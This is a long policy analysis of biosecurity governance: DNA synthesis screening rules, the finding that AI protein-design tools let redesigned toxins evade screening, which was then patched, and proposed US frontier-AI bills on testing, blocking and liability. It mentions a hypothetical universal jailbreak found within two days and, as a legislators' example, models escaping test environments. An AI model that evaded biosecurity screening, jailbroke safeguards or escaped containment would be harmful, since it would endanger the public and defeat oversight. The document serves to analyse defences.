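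RAND researchers proposed a plan of nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The plan combines disrupting access to materials with controlling dangerous information, looking for signs of misuse and deterring attackers. In biology, the most developed control on supply is synthesis screening, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA or RNA check orders and customers for signs of danger.

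### How suppliers check an order

A scientist who needs a particular piece of DNA can send its sequence, a string of chemical units called nucleotides, to a company that makes the molecule and mails it. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this step a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical instructions for making a protein.

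To screen an order, the supplier uses software to compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. A match does not prove bad intent, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government required it. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private firms had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

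Industry also did much of the work of deciding what the software should look for. Government lists of dangerous agents do not specify which sequences to flag, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, therefore maintains a shared database of sequences. In 2025 it set up a separate body where a wider group of experts is working out what every screening system should catch.

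### The American policy of November 2026

A US framework from April 2024 told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. The government relied mainly on the suppliers' own word that they did so. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

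The new policy will come fully into force in October 2027. It covers orders of at least 50 nucleotides, and also benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. NTI and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describe how it divides the work:

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Buy only from approved suppliers | Researchers and institutions with federal life sciences funding |
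| Verify customers and keep records for at least eight years | Suppliers |
| Check sequences | Screeners that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified |
| Set the standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences | NIST |
| Test screeners and suppliers by trying to defeat their checks | NIST |
| Publish the list of approved suppliers | The health department, working with the agriculture department |
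| Report flagged orders | Screeners, to authorities such as the FBI; suppliers also report concerns they cannot resolve |

This divides duties more completely than any AI law in force. The supplier checks orders day to day, a public body sets the standard and tests whether suppliers meet it, and police hear about suspicious orders before anyone is hurt. California's AI law requires a report on CBRN misuse only after harm has occurred.

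The penalties fall mainly on buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Suppliers have a commercial reason to comply, because federally funded laboratories may buy only from companies on the approved list.

Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, but he finds some key terms vague and considers the 50-nucleotide minimum a weakness.

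The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is a larger gap. Many suppliers serve both publicly and privately funded customers and may screen them all. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can charge less than suppliers that do.

Money is another weakness. NIST has to write standards, verify screeners and test suppliers, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts the money will arrive in time. NIST also houses CAISI, which was already short of staff.

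### Bills that would cover every customer

Congress could close the funding gap and cover private customers. In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding screening rules. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the rules would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers, and auditors and testers would check compliance.

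The bill, S. 3741, went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and in mid-November NTI still listed it among the proposals awaiting action. A bipartisan House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced only on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*.

A narrower bill, H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has made more progress. It went from the House to the Senate in July, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening from 2027 to 2031, but would not require anyone to screen. Any of the three bills that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will expire. NTI wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to combine their bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

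The industry is unusually willing to accept regulation. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. In June 2026, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Companies that already screen have a commercial motive as well as a public-spirited one, because they would lose little from a binding rule and their cheaper competitors would have to screen too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

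The British government chose voluntary guidance, which it published in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the European Union. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it can bind suppliers. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them.

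### A weakness that AI exposed

Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but AI can design proteins that do not closely resemble anything known. Microsoft scientists Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz tested whether protein-design tools could rework toxic proteins to pass the screening while keeping their structure and potentially their function. Horvitz said the tools could do this, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*.

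*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a study in *Science*, found that screening software missed thousands of redesigned sequences. Before publishing the results, the team worked with the software's makers to correct the weakness, alerted the US government, and had the update sent to DNA suppliers around the world.

In a second trial, the updated software caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade journalist Donlon. The 3 per cent it missed still matter, since an attacker would need only one that worked. But the sequences were computer predictions, and the study did not establish whether the proteins would actually be toxic. The figures therefore measure how well the software recognises suspicious designs, not how many usable weapons it would stop.

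No single party could have done all of this. Microsoft knew what the design tools could do, the software makers could change the screening programs, and the suppliers had to install the update. Their method resembled the private disclosure that O'Brien and colleagues propose for dangerous AI capabilities.

The cooperation was also voluntary. If Microsoft had not looked for the weakness, no law would have required another company to do so. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that screening against lists is uneven across the industry and will probably miss more AI-generated agents over time. It recommends that the government plan a standard screening system that uses AI. Under the November policy, NIST is supposed to test screeners regularly, so the search for such weaknesses would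 no longer depend on one company's initiative.

### Tools that universities build

Microsoft's team used biological design tools, AI systems that learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins and other biological agents. Scientists use these tools to develop vaccines and medicines. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that accurate predictions reduce the number of experiments a weapons team would need, and that new designs could be more harmful than anything in nature.

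Design tools are harder to use than chatbots, so Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from skilled, well-funded groups such as state weapons programmes. They also expected the tools to become easier to use, especially when combined with language models.

Rules for large AI developers mostly don't cover biological design tools. RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, which would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. The European Union's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, is about 27,000 times higher, and California's is about 270,000 times higher. Lowering the thresholds far enough to include RoseTTAFold would also cover a huge number of harmless models.

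Developers of biological design tools are also harder to supervise than a few frontier AI companies, because they include university groups and small firms in many countries. Many publish their code and weights so that other scientists can check and build on their work. Few have the money or expertise for serious cybersecurity. Nearly all open-source licences disclaim liability for misuse.

Moulange and colleagues list 25 possible measures and sort them by who would have to act: governments, developers or both. Export controls, wider liability and compulsory synthesis screening need government regulation. Developers had already begun to do some of the others voluntarily, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and offering them through a controlled service. The paper picks out seven measures as especially promising:

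- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- reporting vulnerabilities
- giving access through a controlled service
- checking the identity of users
- screening DNA and RNA orders
- securing laboratory equipment
- building shared infrastructure for distributing models

Some of the 25 measures do not work once a developer has published the model's weights. Screening orders and securing equipment still work, because a user has to turn the design into a physical molecule. Shared infrastructure could help with the shortage of security staff, since one well-run service could host the riskiest tools for many universities.

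Research funders could also help prevent misuse, though Moulange and colleagues do not develop the idea. The November policy on DNA makes safe purchasing a condition of federal grants. A similar condition could require a university to test a high-risk design tool before publishing it, and the grant could pay for the testing. This would cover many academic developers without a new licensing system, but not developers who are privately funded or abroad.

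### Agreeing on the response beforehand

RAND proposed a more systematic approach on 8 December 2026. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026) links specific hazardous capabilities to policy responses in an "if-then" scheme. If a tool crosses a defined threshold, policymakers take the action they have already chosen for it. The scheme also includes preparatory steps so that officials have a response ready when they need it.

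As a hypothetical example, the threshold might be a tool that regularly produces designs that current screening software misses. The agreed response might be an urgent software update for suppliers and a temporary restriction on the tool. Officials could start work on the update earlier, when scientists begin collecting the kind of data needed to train such a tool.

A company's safety framework has a similar structure, but it covers only that company's models, and the company can change its thresholds. A public scheme could apply to every biological tool, including those from laboratories without a framework. Berke and colleagues observe that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way, and current governance cannot respond to new capabilities in near real time.

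Specialists at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported if-then thresholds, and preferred measurable signs of risk to broad hypothetical scenarios. Their support does not show that the thresholds would work. Someone has to measure the capability, and someone with legal power has to carry out the response. CSIS wants CAISI to evaluate the most advanced design tools, including non-commercial ones, but CAISI would need more people.

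A university may also publish a tool before anyone tests it. The useful responses to open tools are therefore those that work without the developer's help, such as better screening or faster vaccine development.

### The chemical programme that lapsed

Chemistry has design tools too, and a user would still need ingredients to make anything designed with them. The United States used to have a programme to stop terrorists from getting dangerous chemicals from industrial sites, called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2007, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

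Any site that held certain quantities of any of about 300 chemicals had to report them. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then decided which sites were at high risk, and those had to write a security plan. About 3,200 sites were in this group, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. Like the food safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe, the programme made companies plan for their own risks and let officials inspect the result.

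The legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of a two-year extension before the Senate left for its summer break, Axios reported in *So long CFATS for now* (2023).

CISA can no longer inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. It offers voluntary advice instead. Industry groups and police organisations have supported efforts to bring the programme back. The compliance firm 3E describes one of these efforts, an amendment to a defence bill. Congress does not appear to have restored the programme.

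Sites may have kept their existing fences and guards, so the lapse did not necessarily make them less secure. But officials can no longer check, and a thief would choose a site that had neglected its security. The lapse is relevant to the argument that a duty should move from companies to the state because companies break promises. Anthropic changed its promise to pause by rewriting a document. Congress also let a popular security programme end, because it did not hold a vote in time.

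A legislature can reduce this risk by passing a security law without an expiry date, or by keeping the old rules in force until it votes on new ones. The DNA policy is more exposed than a law would be, because a future president can revise it without asking Congress.

### Protection against every model

Supply controls work even against an attacker who uses no AI. Batalis recommends such measures in *Anticipating Biological Risk* because pathogens and toxins could already cause great harm without AI. Suppose the best model an attacker can get raises the chance of completing a dangerous task from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. If supply controls stop half of all attempts, the chance falls to 3 per cent, and the attacker cannot raise it by switching to an open-weight model.

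The benefit is smaller if some attempts do not need the controlled item. If 60 per cent of attempts depend on ordered DNA and screening stops half of those, it stops 30 per cent of all attempts, and the chance falls only from 6 per cent to 4.2 per cent. Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes this objection to the new policy. There are many ways to alter an organism without synthesizing its DNA from scratch, and some dangerous organisms occur in nature.

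An attacker can also look for the least careful supplier, just as a user can look for the least protected model. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80 per cent did so, a fifth would still not screen, and an attacker who knew which ones they were could always choose one of them.

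Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers would fill their orders. The American plan to publish a list of approved suppliers partly conflicts with this aim. Honest researchers need the list to know where they may buy, but it also reveals which companies the government has not approved. The best solution would be to cover every supplier, so that the list would reveal nothing useful to attackers.

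Foreign suppliers are the hardest to cover because the November policy applies only in the United States. Many of them may agree to screen for access to the American market, but not those that sell mainly elsewhere.

Benchtop DNA synthesis machines could let a buyer avoid suppliers altogether. Under the new policy, a machine sold to a federally funded laboratory may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall notes that this applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones, but does not require it. Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone who works full-time on securing these machines.

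Technical progress may also weaken screening. Monrad and colleagues write that new ways of assembling DNA have made checks on gene-length orders insufficient on their own, and that AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate unless those procedures improve. They have campaigned for screening and are supporting work on both problems, but they say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

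AI developers' safeguards still help here, because a model that refuses to help someone deceive a supplier makes the supplier's checks more reliable. A supplier's warning could also help a developer. A flagged order and a banned account might each look harmless until someone connects them, which at present only an investigator with access to both could do. Sentinel Bio is looking for better ways to pass such signals to the police. It is also starting a programme on other points of supply, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens.

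H.R. 3029 would authorise a modest $5 million a year for NIST, less than the cost of three laboratory trials like the one in Cambridge. Gronvall supports screening but considers it one tool among many, and would put more resources into vaccines, hospital preparations and other defences that would also help in a natural pandemic.

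## Proposed US laws: who would test, who could block a release and who would pay

The bills on DNA synthesis would regulate suppliers. Three other proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would regulate the developers of the most capable AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that under each proposal a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block models it found dangerous. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

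None of these bills is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Obernolte introduced the part on frontier developers as H.R. 9925 on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally backed the new version. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

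Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. As with the DNA bills, any of the three that has not passed by early January will expire. Democrats will then control Congress, which makes a new attempt more likely to succeed, but President Trump could still veto it.

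All three proposals would presumably regulate Anthropic. The company has made two proposals of its own, a policy framework in June and a draft bill that leaked in October.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Developer, then an independent evaluator | Evaluators that certify themselves |
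| Who sets the threshold | No binding federal safety standard | Regulator, through its approvals | Government | Developer and evaluator, in their risk assessments | The statute |
| Who can block | Government | Regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary | An agency or a court | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| What someone must show | That the model is dangerous | That the model deserves approval | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous | One of four violations | An imminent catastrophic risk |
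| Who is liable | No new rule in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | No new rule in the same comparison | Developer, for a model's unintended actions against others | Developer, under existing state law | Developer, under existing state law |
| CBRN risks named | Probably all four, if it follows the June draft | None in the same comparison | None in the sponsors' announcement | Biological | Biological |

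### Which weapons the proposals cover

A law's list of risks matters because developers will test for what is on it. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) lists biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Anthropic chose these risks because it considers them severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The framework mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons only when it recommends that governments and developers share intelligence about all CBRN threats.

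This list is narrower than Anthropic's own practice, since the company's February risk report also covered chemical weapons. A developer could obey a law based on the list without running a test like Amazon's, which found that a model gave material help with radiological plans.

The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act was broader. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft defined catastrophic risk much as state laws do but did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, so a series of small chemical poisonings might have counted. The draft also did not require a reportable safety incident to involve actual harm, which would have removed one of the main weaknesses of California's reporting rule.

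The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would give the regulator power over dangerous models generally. That power could cover all four kinds of weapon if the regulator decided to test for them. The sponsors are currently focused on other risks. The examples in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) are models that escape from test environments and hack other companies.

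### How Anthropic's framework would work

Anthropic's framework would apply to companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is the same as Europe's. The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal and would cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing. But a firm with $300 million in AI revenue and a $700 million research budget would have no duties, however dangerous its model. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

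Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would have to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and readers of the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone who has seen everything. That would be hard to do for biology, because the details that justify a conclusion may be the ones an attacker wants. The company would also certify each year that it had followed its safety framework.

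Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has yet been harmed, which California's law does not cover. Developers would probably not have to report a failure like Anthropic's, in which biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, because nobody stole the weights and no harm came to light.

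Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would have to start engaging an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then say in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. Here the framework goes further than Anthropic's own voluntary policy, which requires outside review only for some models that can speed up AI research.

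Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be a way to block unsafe models but offers options instead of a single answer. In its main option, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- the company did not complete and publish its system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
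- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place

The agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. For the first three violations, the agency would not need to prove that a model is dangerous, which is useful in biology because such proof is slow to obtain. If a company gave its evaluator only three days with a new model, the agency could hold up the next release for that reason alone.

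The framework also suggests limits on the agency. It might have to sue instead of imposing a remedy itself. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its actions in an expedited court review. The agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

That last limit wastes the government's main advantage, its access to secret intelligence. Suppose officials conclude from such intelligence that a model would help a group they are watching, but the company's evaluator, who has no security clearance, rates the risk as low. The agency could act only if it found fault with the evaluator's qualifications, independence, time or access.

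Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the agency's power, since it would have to obey the agency and the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June. But some of the framework's other duties would cost Anthropic money and expose it to public criticism, so the framework does not simply serve the company's interests.

### The draft bill that leaked

Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.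 An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that judges would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judges would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require them to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

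The draft also departs from Anthropic's framework on state law. In June Anthropic wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, yet the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim credits the draft, though, with good rules on company security.

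Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise the language on state laws and had taken its harm thresholds from California. He defended giving courts a meaningful role to guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, instead wants the government to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI are irreversible.

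The word "imminent" is a poor fit for biological weapons because someone who uses a model to make a pathogen may need months. On the day of a hearing, there may be no imminent attack even if the model is already giving dangerous help.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. Unlike the leaked draft, power over training would let the government act before staff, contractors or thieves could use a dangerous model.

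### One dangerous model under two bills

Suppose a large American developer trains a model that beats experts on every biological benchmark. In a small trial, beginners using a copy without safeguards solve twice as many laboratory problems as beginners who have only the web. The company's classifiers stop most dangerous requests, but testers find a universal jailbreak within two days.

Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators inside an AI company would test a model before the company deployed it, even internally. The model would have to meet a government safety standard, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release. The evaluators would have the same imperfect evidence as the company, but the Secretary could act on it without showing that an attack was imminent.

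However, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely on emergency orders, which the sponsors intend for a "serious and immediate danger". A developer could argue, as it could under Anthropic's draft, that the danger was not immediate because no attack was close.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the developer would choose an evaluator that had certified itself. Evaluations would be periodic, so the model might go on sale before the next one. If the evaluator reported a risk, the Commerce Department would go to court. The developer's lawyers could argue that an attacker would need months, that rival models were nearly as good and that thousands of scientists relied on this one. A judge who had to weigh the harm to the developer and its users might well agree.

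The difference would be greater if the developer planned to publish the weights. The SAFE AI draft would allow a refusal before publication, whereas a court order after publication could not recall the copies. If the dangerous ability were radiological, the Secretary could still act under the SAFE AI draft, but Anthropic's draft would probably not apply.

### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

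The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills and both of Anthropic's proposals depend on outside evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator could still lose next year's contract for being too strict.

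A licence would at least exclude incompetent evaluators. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have had CAISI, the government's testing centre, certify evaluators. According to IAPP, large developers would have needed an audit twice a year, and evaluators would have been shielded from liability. Without that shield, few organisations might accept work in which one missed danger could bankrupt them, but the shield also means that a careless evaluator risks little more than its licence and reputation.

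Anthropic's framework contains a better remedy for lenient evaluators than its draft bill does. Officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. A company could not then reward an evaluator for leniency, because it would neither choose nor pay the evaluator. Random assignment requires enough evaluators to choose from, but few organisations can test models for CBRN dangers, and several of those already work for both developers and the European Commission.

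The SAFE AI draft avoids the problem by having government employees do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch.

Government testers would need far more money than they have. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which now gets $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). It would also have let the centre pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The extra $85 million would cover more than 40 laboratory trials like the one in Cambridge, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and few people can run such trials.

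In a letter that ARI (2026) published, about twenty advocacy groups asked Senate leaders in September for compulsory, independent audits. They also want the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models professionally and could gain work from such a law. That is a reason to examine the details of the audits closely, but not to prefer that companies check themselves.

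### Approval before release or action afterwards

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. The main practical difference from Anthropic's draft is that unclear evidence or slow officials would delay a release, whereas under the draft the model would stay on the market until a court decided otherwise.

Critics quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* argue that requiring advance approval would slow releases, make it harder for new companies to enter the market and concentrate power in regulators. For biology the delay could be long, because a laboratory trial takes months, and drug researchers who could have used the model would have to work without it in the meantime.

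The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, because acting after release is too late. The case is weaker for closed models but still applies, because an attacker can save the answers before the government acts.

Under OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that CAISI's capacity limits the strength of such a requirement. If five developers each released six models a year, and each evaluation occupied a team for four weeks, the evaluations would take 120 team-weeks a year. Two teams could provide at most 104, so about four models a year would reach the public without a completed evaluation.

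Officials could save time by following a model from the start of its development. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, favours putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies. The monitors would already know the model when the company asked to release it, but after years of working alongside the company's staff, they may come to share the staff's outlook.

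An approval could also come with conditions. SecureBio wants a national standard that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. A regulator could then approve the general model immediately and restrict its biological functions to vetted scientists until there is better evidence. Most customers would be unaffected, but a scientist who doesn't work at a recognised institution might wait a long time for access.

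### Regulatory capture and political misuse

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that a leading company asks for expensive rules because it can afford them and smaller rivals cannot. Anthropic's framework largely answers this version of the charge by exempting companies below its revenue and spending thresholds. The original FRONTIER Act also set different duties for developers of different sizes.

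An industry can also capture regulation by obtaining rules too weak to constrain it, which critics of the leaked draft say is the problem here. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. Exempting small companies does not prevent this kind of capture. A better protection is a regulator that can tighten its standards without the consent of the companies that helped draft the law. Anthropic's bill would not let the Commerce Department do this.

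The James Madison Institute warns that governments will use the power to block releases for political ends. This warning applies especially to a licence, because officials can punish a company by leaving its application undecided, without accusing it of anything. Each week of delay helps its competitors.

But the government has shown that it can stop a release without a licensing law. In the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer predict that unexplained export orders will make companies delay new models. The Cato Institute (2026), which is usually sceptical of regulation, concludes that the June withdrawal strengthened the case for Congress to pass a governance framework. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

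A statute would help only if it limited the regulator's power as well as granting it, for example through the deadlines, stated reasons and court review that critics of the administration have proposed. Anthropic's proposed rule that equally capable models must get equal treatment would also help, because a developer could ask how its model differed from a rival's approved one. Congress could adopt that rule and still let the regulator act on its own evidence.

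### Who would pay for the harm

Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to prove that a developer was careless. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm its product caused, however careful it had been. Victims would avoid a difficult argument about the state of the art in AI safety, but they would still have to show that the model made a difference to the attack. Strict liability also doesn't solve Shavell's other problem, that a company cannot pay more than it owns.

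The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft covers unintended actions that a model takes against third parties, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. It fits less well when a model explains a technique and a person later carries out the attack, so CBRN misuse might remain under existing law.

Other senators have proposed broader changes. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability framework for AI, according to congress.wiki. The RISE Act of 2025 would give developers a conditional shield from liability if they disclose how they train and specify their models. VentureBeat (2025) calls it the first bill to pair such a shield with disclosure requirements. Neither bill appears to have passed. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to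 take reasonable precautions, and on a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws.

SecureBio wants a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, for developers that submit their models to independent testing and deal with the risks it finds. It would also require independent biological tests for every model the government buys or deploys. A company that tests thoroughly creates records that victims could later use against it, so without a safe harbour its lawyers might advise it not to look for risks.

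The protection could also discourage safeguards beyond those the tests require. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million poisoning from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. A developer certain to have to pay for the harm would buy the safeguard, because it reduces expected damages by $20 million, but a fully protected developer would save nothing in damages and might not. The protection should therefore cover only the dangers that the tests examined and the company addressed, and a company that hid a result should lose it.

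Under Anthropic's framework, complying with federal rules would give a developer neither immunity nor a presumption in its favour under state law. OpenAI's proposals also rule out a blanket safe harbour for severe harm, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute treats liability as the backstop that would give the other duties force.

Insurers can reward careful customers with lower premiums, but NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* explains why biology is difficult for insurers. One company may supply the AI model, another the DNA and a third the laboratory, and none sees the whole project. A biological release can also spread across borders and keep causing harm after everyone involved has stopped work, which leaves it unclear which country's courts decide the case and which insurance policy pays.

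Extreme losses are also hard to insure. For the $1 trillion attack in the earlier example, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year would make the fair annual premium $100 million. But nobody knows the chance that precisely. At 1 in 1,000 the premium would be $1 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be $10 million. Even if $100 million were the right premium, an insurer would need 10,000 years to collect enough to pay one claim.

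Compulsory insurance is more realistic for smaller attacks. A law could require each developer to carry, say, $1 billion in cover, which would give the insurer a financial reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. The public would bear most of the loss from a larger attack, regardless of the liability rules.

### Panjabi's triggers

Most of these proposals leave officials or judges to decide what counts as too dangerous when a worrying model appears. Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, wants them to decide beforehand. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to brief the president at once. His team had already agreed that the sign of an emergency would be sustained transmission between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised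 waiting.

He proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each with a paired action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert | Independent evaluators red-team models before release |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
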